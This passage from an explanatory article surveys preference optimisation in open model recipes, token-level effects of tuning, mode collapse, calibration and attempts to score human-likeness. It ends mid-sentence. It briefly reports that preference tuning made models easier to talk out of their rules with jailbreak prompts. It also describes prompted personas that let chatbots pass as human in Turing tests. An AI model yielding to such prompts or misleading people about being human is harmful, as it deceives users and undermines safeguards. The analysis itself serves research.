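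The RLHF objective would penalise this policy heavily because it averages over everything the policy might write, including quiz questions. This policy scores −1.04, while the untrained reference model scores −0.10. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so if we scale down its probabilities for all the replies in the data and distribute the freed probability among other replies in any way.

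Preferred replies often become less probable during preference training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Kim and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair. As expected, the preferred reply became more probable and the rejected one less probable. A reply similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more probable. When they instead took one step on a whole dataset, many of the preferred replies became less probable. They explain that replies in different pairs resemble each other, so making a rejected reply in one pair less probable can do the same to a preferred reply in another. They present this as part of the cause, and their experiment doesn't support a stronger claim.

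A fixed set of pairs also becomes outdated as training goes on. The policy begins to write replies that nobody has compared, and DPO has no direct information about their quality. PPO has less of this problem because the reward model scores what the policy writes now, although those scores may be wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend online DPO, in which the developer repeatedly samples new replies from the current model, labels them and trains again. Tülu 3 adopted only part of this approach by including replies from the SFT model, where DPO starts. Including them raised the average score compared with using only pairs written by other models.

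Overtraining is another risk. If 73 per cent of judges prefer the friendly sentence, the average loss is lowest when that sentence's implicit reward is ahead by 1. With only one label per pair, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. The team ran an early test with the learning rate and β they later chose for the final 8B model, but with smaller batches. One pass through the data raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while three passes lowered it to 53.4. A larger β limited the damage from three passes, with scores of 46.8 at β = 2, 55.2 at β = 10 and 55.7 at β = 15, the same as before training.

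### What each stage gained

Lambert and colleagues report scores after each stage. "Final" is the model after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 scores | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
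| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement after SFT. For the 8B model, it added 4.1 points to the average, and reinforcement learning added 0.4. When the team repeated SFT with different random seeds, the 8B averages varied by only 0.3 points, so the gain from DPO is clearly real, but the gain from reinforcement learning is barely larger than that variation. The 70B averages varied by 2.6 points across seeds, so the 3.6-point gain from DPO is less certain. All of these scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the team used the same benchmarks to choose its training data.

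The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the replies with GPT-4 Turbo's. This benchmark is the most similar to the training signal, because a language model also rated the training pairs. It measures how well Tülu 3 learned to write replies that language models rate highly. We would need human ratings to know whether people liked the replies as much.

The other results fit the idea that preference optimisation selects among abilities a model already has. Recall of obscure facts stayed the same or fell, while mathematics improved a great deal, even though GPT-4o had rated the replies for general qualities such as helpfulness. A model that sometimes solves a problem can improve by making its better attempts more probable, but it can't recall a fact it never learned. The exception in mathematics was the 405B model, whose MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 with DPO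 before reinforcement learning raised it to 67.3.

Safety got worse at each stage, mostly because the models became easier to trick. On Do Anything Now, a set of prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules, the 8B model's score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 at the end. Its score rose from 90.4 to 93.3 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. The models probably became easier to trick because the preference pairs rewarded following instructions, and these attacks are written as instructions. Deference to the user in the same checkpoints is covered in a later section.

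### Rewards from a checking program

For the last stage, Lambert and colleagues went back to PPO but replaced the reward model with a program. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, and the reward is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. For instructions such as a word limit, a short script checks whether the reply meets the requirement. The objective keeps the KL penalty.

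The reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so this stage isn't preference optimisation as the report uses the term. A confident tone or a friendly opening can't raise the checker's score, but the checker only works on tasks with a definite answer and doesn't assess how the solution reads. When the team added a reward model's scores to the checker's, the results became noisier. A reward model trained on the preference pairs did help as the starting point for PPO's value model.

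The improvements were narrow. The 8B model improved most on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. The training problems came from the training portions of the first two, and the constraints came from the same list as IFEval's. Some runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests, and the average score generally fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

### DPO compared with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for a large general chatbot.

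Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO twice. They first started from an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. Standard DPO lowered the score to 55.2, and the better of two PPO runs lowered it to 55.5. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the checkpoint, though the team tried more settings for it than for PPO. Later they trained with both methods on the same prompts, using a reward model for PPO that they did not try to improve. PPO did slightly worse and used about 14 times as much machine time, running for about 28 hours on two machines while DPO needed about 4 hours on one.

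The researchers say that more tuning could have raised PPO's scores. Their result therefore supports DPO as the better choice when effort is limited, but leaves open which method is better if effort were no constraint. Pan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which poor data and pairs unlike the model's own writing hurt DPO more than PPO. One would expect this, since DPO doesn't train on what the policy currently writes.

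### What makes a useful pair

Adding preference pairs helped when they included new prompts. The Tülu team expanded one dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining replies to the same prompts, and the average score hardly changed. Using more distinct prompts raised it. The 8B model scored 1.8 points higher when trained on the team's final mixture than on UltraFeedback, a popular public preference dataset, and the 70B model scored 3.3 points higher.

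Pan and colleagues tested the two halves of a pair separately. Better preferred replies consistently improved the trained model, while better or worse rejected replies made little difference. Their theory gives a reason. If the preferred and rejected replies are drawn independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y) × [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

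When β = 1 and the rejected replies come from the reference model, π_ref and π_l cancel, leaving π_w. The trained model then imitates the preferred replies and can't improve on them.

*Olmo 3*, which describes the institute's models from late 2025, reached a different conclusion. For Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, every preferred reply came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Further SFT on these replies made Olmo 3 worse. But when the researchers paired each reply with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, DPO on the pairs improved it. The paper argues that the gap in quality between the two replies matters more than the quality of either.

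Pan and colleagues' formula suggests how both findings could be true. If the rejected replies come from a model much weaker than the reference, their distribution doesn't cancel out the reference model's. The ratio π_w/π_l is then higher for replies with the traits that distinguish the strong model from the weak one, and DPO pushes the reference model further towards those traits, possibly beyond the strong model's own level. The experiments also started from different models, and a model that has already learned all it can from imitation has a greater need for contrasting replies.

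### Open recipes since Tülu 3

The institute carried the recipe over to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the first step, which adopted Tülu 3's practices and extended the final stage. Olmo 3 keeps the order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but the last stage does far more of the work than it did in Tülu 3. These are the scores for the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final |
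|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO still accounted for most of the gain in programming and open-ended chat, but all of the gain in following precise instructions came from reinforcement learning. The roughly 100,000 prompts used in the reinforcement learning stage cover mathematics, programming, instructions and general chat. Chat replies can't be checked against a correct answer, so a language model scores them. This part of the stage is therefore a form of preference optimisation, with an LLM judge in place of the reward model.

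AI labelling has also changed since Tülu 3, for which GPT-4o read and rated each reply. For Olmo 3 Think, no person or model judged the individual pairs. The team assumed the larger model's reply was better, even where the small model did well. It chose this method partly because Tülu's procedure needs a varied pool of models, and few open models produced reasoning traces. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, the team combined such pairs with judge-labelled ones and found that each type added a benefit. It also adjusted the lengths of replies in the data to encourage concise answers, correcting for the same bias that led the Tülu team to divide by length.

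A more recent open recipe applies preference optimisation later in training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes 8- and 70-billion-parameter models from a group of Swiss public institutions. The models went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then DPO. The pairs again come from a pool of model-written replies, which a judge model scored against written criteria. The team used online pairs for the 8B model, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and mixed them with pairs prepared in advance for the 70B.

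The team then trained the smaller model in one more stage to follow the Apertus charter, a published statement of the principles behind the models' behaviour. The release includes a checkpoint from before this stage, so anyone can compare the model's replies before and after.

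## Llama 2 before and after tuning, compared token by token

Scores from successive checkpoints, such as those of Tülu 3, show how much a model improved at a task but not which words in its replies changed. To find those words, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their tuned versions one token at a time in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their main example was Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, which Meta made from it with SFT and RLHF.

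### Where the two models disagree

The tuned model first writes a reply to a question, taking its most probable token every time. The researchers then give the base model the same question and the reply up to some point, and check how highly it ranks the token that the tuned model wrote next. They repeat this for every token in the reply. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, the results were:

| Base model's rank for the tuned model's token | Share of tokens |
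|---|---|
| First (unchanged) | 77.7% |
| Second or third (slightly shifted) | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower (strongly shifted) | 7.8% |

Most of the strongly shifted tokens concerned the style of the reply, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Great" (as in "Great question"), "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "Remember", which usually introduces a closing reminder. The facts mostly did not change. Asked for the smallest breed of dog, Llama 2-Chat named the Chihuahua, and the base model also ranked that word first at the same point in the sentence. The two models agreed more as a reply went on, and near the end the base model often gave the tuned model's token a probability close to 1.

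Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Vicuna, another chatbot built on Llama 2, and with the tuned and base versions of Mistral 7B. They found that 5 to 7 per cent of tokens shifted strongly across the three pairs, and that the shifted words were much the same in each. Vicuna and the tuned Mistral had only been through SFT, so a model can evidently learn the assistant's style without any preference optimisation of its own. RLHF may still influence that style indirectly, because developers often take their example replies from chatbots that had it.

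The method compares how the models rank tokens but not the probabilities they assign, so it could miss a large loss of variety. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gives it 0.99, the token counts as unchanged as long as both rank it first.

### Why a few tokens can redirect a whole reply

The 7.8 per cent share understates the change because it counts every token equally. Replacing "can" with "cannot" turns an answer into a refusal, but it counts no more than changing a comma. The base model also predicts each token from everything the tuned model has written so far, which provides a good deal of information about the kind of text it is continuing.

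The France example from the first section, a mix of 40 per cent quizzes, 35 per cent forum threads and 25 per cent plain answers, shows how much this can matter. Suppose "Thank you for asking!" follows the question in one plain answer in 100, one forum thread in 1,000 and one quiz in 100,000. The base model would then write these words only 0.3 per cent of the time. But once they are in the text, the probability that it is continuing a plain answer rises from 25 to 88 per cent, and it needs little further help to answer the question. Lin and colleagues saw the same effect with the question about dogs, which the base model answered fluently when the reply began "Thank you for asking! The".

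A tuned model's replies to the same prompt also share phrases later in the text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) drew 100 replies to each of 80 short prompts from base models and from models tuned with RLHF. They sampled more freely from the tuned models to give both sets of replies a similar variety of short phrases. On average, 60 per cent of a tuned model's replies to a prompt still contained the same 10-gram (a run of ten words or word pieces), and a quarter shared a 25-gram, which is about a sentence. The researchers aligned the replies using software designed for comparing genetic sequences and found the most overlap near the beginning and the end. They call the repeated phrases "anchor spans" and suggest that these work like an outline, with most of the variation in the text between them.

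### Three examples instead of tuning

If a few opening words can steer a base model towards a good answer, a good prompt should achieve much of what tuning does. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt they call URIAL, which contains general instructions for an assistant and three example exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in total. They wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suited the question and a short summary. In one example, the assistant politely declines to help torture a friend who stole some money.

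GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT rated their safety. These are the average scores:

| Model | Base, question in a simple template | Base with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With plain examples and no general instructions, the 7B Llama 2 scored only 3.18, so most of the gain came from the instructions and the style of the examples. Its safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 when the prompt had eight examples.

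These results show that a strong base model can write like an assistant without any change to its parameters. They are weaker evidence that its answers are as good as a tuned model's. OpenAI's chatbots judged the answers, and the examples imitated their style. People who compared pairs of replies agreed with the GPT judges 87.8 per cent of the time, but good presentation can sway people too. On MT-Bench, an established test for chat models, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that URIAL did worse than instruction tuning, especially with more capable base models. Lin and colleagues also say that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and interactive agents.

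### Is tuning superficial?

Lin and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough to tune the model.

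Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference optimisation. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from a collection of language tasks. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with three commercial systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent of cases. The figure was 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 43 per cent against GPT-4.

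This is impressive for 1,000 examples, but ties count in LIMA's favour, and people still preferred GPT-4 in 57 per cent of cases. The systems also had different base models. We would learn more about preference optimisation by adding it to LIMA and comparing the two versions. LIMA was also weak on safety. It had seen only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

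Tülu 3 provides the before-and-after comparison that LIMA lacks. In the 8B model, DPO left recall of obscure facts unchanged but greatly improved performance on competition mathematics. The unchanged recall fits the hypothesis well, but the improvement in mathematics is hard to describe as a change of format, unless "format" includes writing out a correct solution more often. Comparing tokens would be a poor way to measure this improvement, because a single wrong digit can make a solution incorrect even when every other token is the same.

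Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on what counts as a capability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for leaving this undefined, and points out that its supporters rely on different kinds of evidence. Some show that tuning needs few examples, some that it needs to change few parameters, and others that a prompt alone is enough. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), such results show that superficial methods work to some degree, but not how much of tuning is superficial.

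The evidence best supports the narrower claim that tuning mainly selects among replies the base model could already produce. This selection can still greatly affect how often answers are right and how many different answers a user sees.

### Which stage reduces variety

"Mode collapse" is a model's tendency to keep giving the same few replies when many would be acceptable. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured this after each stage of tuning, with two base models and two kinds of task, summarising and following instructions. RLHF significantly reduced the variety of outputs compared with SFT, on a range of measures. It also made the models better at handling prompts unlike those in the training data, and this advantage grew as the prompts became less familiar. Some developers may therefore accept the loss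 of variety.

An earlier, less formal experiment had suggested the opposite. Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared OpenAI models on prompts that asked for a random integer. It measured the entropy of the next token, −Σ p log p, which is zero if one token has all the probability and 4.6 if 101 integers are equally likely. On the original prompts, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples without RLHF, strongly favoured a few numbers, while text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not. The post suggested that the KL penalty might preserve variety.

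The experiment covered only a few prompts, and OpenAI had published little about how it trained either model. A commenter also objected that next-token entropy doesn't always capture the sameness that readers notice. A model may have many ways to continue each sentence and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter had found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than its predecessor when writing poetry.

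*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs. In a controlled series of models, SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Kirk et al. and Conjecture could therefore both be right about what they measured.

SFT does not always reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the variety of models' outputs with that of the text they were meant to match. Some models had too little variety and others too much, and fine-tuning could correct both problems. This makes sense because SFT, unlike preference optimisation, trains a model to match the proportions in its examples, so a varied set of examples should produce a varied model.

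### The preference for typical text

The optimal policy from the section on InstructGPT suggests one reason why preference optimisation would narrow a model's output. If every acceptable reply had the same reward, the policy would keep the reference model's proportions among them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people don't reward them equally, because they tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

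r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the reply, and the second term is larger for text that the reference model finds more probable. The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

because exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) equals π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Whenever α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which makes common replies more common and rare ones rarer.

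Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the exponent is 1.5 and the shares become 58, 27 and 15 per cent. If β falls to 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the first joke's share rises to 95 per cent. A modest bias can nearly eliminate the other two jokes if the KL penalty is weak.

To check whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. They then tested whether the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another base model, GLM 4.5.

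That is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but some of the effect may not be bias. Raters may prefer the clearer of two equally correct replies, and clearer writing may also be more predictable. We also cannot put 0.57 straight into the formula to calculate how much variety a chatbot loses. The estimate used log-probabilities per token and HelpSteer's rating scale, whereas the formula requires the log-probability of the whole reply and the reward scale used in training.

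If tuning has only made the other replies less probable, a different prompt might bring them back. In a technique they call verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five replies with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one reply at a time and recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety. Models asked directly to name a US state mostly gave a few, such as California and Texas, but the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

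Asking for probabilities may not be the important part of the technique. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8 per cent for coverage, and a version that also asked for probabilities scored 87.2. With a small Llama model, the version with probabilities scored slightly higher, at 93.8 to 92.4. With either prompt, a tuned model can still produce many of the replies it seldom gives by default.

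### Do different chatbots give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much switching chatbots would help a user who finds one repetitive. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and included 25 models in the main analysis. To compare meanings, they turned each reply into a list of numbers called an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

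When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its replies exceeded 0.8 for 79 per cent of requests. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two replies with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues reported similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs, but such pairs usually answer unrelated requests, and the paper notes that they are not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined replies from 43 of the models, comparing pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a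 thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the replies by idea and found that 90.2 per cent of the original metaphors for time used a river, as did 80.5 per cent of 750 new ones from 15 other models. It is unknown whether people would use the river less often, since it is also among the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Rewording the request reduced the repetition somewhat. Across twelve topics, the most common idea's share of the replies they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent with the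 best wordings, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Similarity between companies' models isn't enough to show that preference optimisation caused it. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or text from other models as possible causes. Tülu 3 shows how one model can influence another, since GPT-4o wrote many of its example replies and rated most of its preference pairs.

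### Probabilities that no longer match the odds

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. The pretraining loss encourages this, as the France example showed. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF can make them less so. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave a prominent example, which Conjecture added to its post as a case of RLHF reducing entropy.

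The sharpening that reduces variety would also produce overconfidence. Suppose a calibrated base model gives 70 per cent to one answer and 30 to another. If tuning cubes these probabilities and rescales them, the first answer gets 93 per cent. The model still favours the same answer, which is still right 70 per cent of the time, so the new probability is too high. In this simple case, sampling at a temperature of 3 would restore the original probabilities.

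The effect of real tuning on a model's token probabilities depends on the text it is continuing. Li, Shi and colleagues found that RLHF models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, however, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. No single temperature could correct both differences. Token probabilities also don't measure how confident a reply sounds, as InstructGPT's hedged answer about the cannonball shows, or how firmly a model keeps to its answer when a user objects.

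### How far the writing moved from people's

*Predicting vs. Acting* also offers evidence on whether tuning makes a model write less like a person. Li and colleagues tested how well base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predicted existing texts, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and BBC news. The tuned models were consistently worse, even on chat data, and remained worse after further training on the same kind of text.

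A model's average loss on human text equals the entropy of that text plus KL(human ‖ model). The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so if the loss rises after tuning, the model's KL divergence from human writing has risen by the same amount. The loss can rise because the tuned model has become less likely to write some kinds of human text, even if readers would find its usual replies natural.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises *Do LLMs write like humans?*, a study in which Reinhart and colleagues had six models continue 500-word passages by people and counted linguistic features in the results. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("smiling, she left the room") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, nouns made from other words, such as "development", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used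 "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. A classifier correctly identified whether a text came from a person or from a particular one of the six models 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing.

Other comparisons found a similarly formal and repetitive style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had 50 per cent fewer pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, while people revising a text changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent in most cases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people used a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases than models did. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times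 in its large collection of model-written text and 870 times in the human-written one.

Comparing a model's text only with human writing can't show which stage of training produced these habits. The comparison also needs to account for how much human texts differ from each other. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) does this by dividing the gap between a model's text and a person's by the usual variation between two consecutive passages of human writing. A model can also fail such a comparison because its texts are too alike, even if each one would pass as a person's.

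## Two attempts to measure how human a reply sounds

Comparisons with human writing, like those in the previous section, need large collections of text. Nobody has a formula for scoring how natural a single message sounds, so developers rely on preference judgements. In January 2026, two research groups tried to work with human-likeness more directly. One built a score from Turing tests and trained models to raise it. The other compared an LLM judge with real human replies as sources of training signal. Both were trying to avoid problems that had made simpler measures fail.

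### Comparing a reply with a real one

Early researchers borrowed their measures from machine translation. The standard one, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words a system's output shares with a person's translation. This suits translation fairly well because the source sentence fixes most of the content, but in a conversation many different replies can suit the same message. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), Liu, Lowe and colleagues give the example of somebody who suggests seeing a movie. The real reply was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is reasonable but has a BLEU score of zero.

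The researchers had people rate replies from several systems and checked whether the automatic scores agreed. On conversations from Twitter, the best overlap measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ROUGE, a measure designed for summaries, reached 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure had a correlation clearly different from zero. Comparing word meanings through embeddings did not help much either. The raters did share a standard, since the average ratings of two randomly chosen groups correlated at about 0.95.

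BLEU also gave lower scores to replies that differed in length from the real reply by six words or more, although people rated these replies about as highly as the rest.

### Likelihood and its limits

A language model can score a reply by the probability it gives to the text, without a reference reply to compare it with. This score is usually reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

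Google's chatbot Meena provided the best evidence that perplexity is related to human-likeness. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained several versions of the model on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Crowd workers then judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was necessary because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 per cent of the time. The average of the two percentages was 86 for people and 72 for the version of Meena with the lowest perplexity, 10.2. Across versions, perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in this average.

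The fit is very close, but all the versions learned from the same conversations with the same next-token loss, so we can't expect it to hold between a base model and a tuned one. As the previous section showed, tuned models predict human text worse than their base models do, yet people generally prefer the tuned models' replies.

Perplexity also describes a model's predictions over a whole test set. The most probable reply to a single message can still be a poor one. When the researchers searched for Meena's most probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", they got "Why don't you like the ocean?" and several versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling produced much less probable answers, including one about moving to Hawaii to study marine biology. A developer who rewarded each reply for its likelihood would train the model towards the poor, high-probability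 answers.

Crowd workers often disagreed about the Meena replies. They gave the same label 76 per cent of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66 per cent of the time on whether it was specific. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity. A single label is therefore weak evidence about a reply, though averages over many labels can still be reliable.

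### What people go by when they guess

In a Turing test, a person chats by text and then judges who is human. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public version with one partner per interrogator. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, but they recognised real people only 66 per cent of the time.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators talk to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. The machines received a short instruction to pass as human, either alone or with the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

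| System | Short instruction | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA (a rule-based program from the 1960s) | 23% | not tested |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its parameters, so the test measures the prompt as well as the model. A perfect imitation of the other participants would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, so it matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the actual people did. The score is therefore a poor guide to how closely its messages resembled real people's. The study also didn't compare models before and after tuning, so it can't show whether preference optimisation caused GPT-4o's low score.

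Interrogators most often explained their choices by style (27 per cent of reasons) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many simply said that one partner felt right. Verdicts were most often correct when interrogators cited how a partner handled questions, or a gap in knowledge that an AI would not have. People can therefore tell two partners apart, to some extent, without being able to say which features distinguish them.

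### Sounding human and being preferred

A reply can be better without sounding more like a person, so asking people which reply they prefer does not measure how human it sounds. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures human-like tone using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A text's HumT score is the logarithm of its probability after "He said" or "She said" divided by its probability after "It said". "Hello!" scores above zero, and a piece of computer code scores below zero.

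In all five preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, preferred replies scored lower than rejected ones for sounding human, although the largest difference was only about 4 per cent. Among replies to greetings, the preferred ones scored higher, but not significantly. Some of the overall difference may come from quality rather than tone. In one of their examples, the rejected reply answers a question about the chatbot's age with "i am 30 years old", which sounds human but is false.

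A more direct test gave a less clear result. The researchers used DPO to make a Llama 3 model's tone less human, training it on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply had the lower HumT score. People preferred the new model's replies in 40 per cent of cases and the original's in 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who liked the new replies often called them more concise, and some objected to a machine claiming to be sorry. Those who liked the originals found them friendlier. DPO on randomly chosen pairs also lowered the HumT score somewhat, so ordinary preference data may make a chatbot sound slightly less human, at least in tone, which is all HumT measures.

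### HAL's score from Turing tests

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) set out to build a score for human-likeness that developers could inspect and use in training. They started from the transcripts of the 2025 Turing tests and removed games in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557. Interrogators had identified the human in 54.58 per cent of these games, but accuracy varied widely by opponent. In the original study, interrogators were right 77 per cent of the time against ELIZA and 27 per cent against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

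Because the interrogators' explanations were inconsistent and often wrong, the researchers gave both transcripts from each game to language models. Each model had to pick the human and write three to five statements about what had helped it decide. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 64.81 per cent, while the smallest model scored 38.73 per cent, well below chance. The researchers grouped GPT-5's 2,735 statements, many of which were repeats, and condensed them into 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."

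GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, looking only at the messages of the person or machine being judged. A logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that best separates two groups, learned to tell people from machines. With the 16 traits that had the largest weights, it was right 77.12 per cent of the time on conversations held out from the fitting, against 77.47 with all 32. These figures are probably a little optimistic, since the traits themselves came from the same games. The final score is

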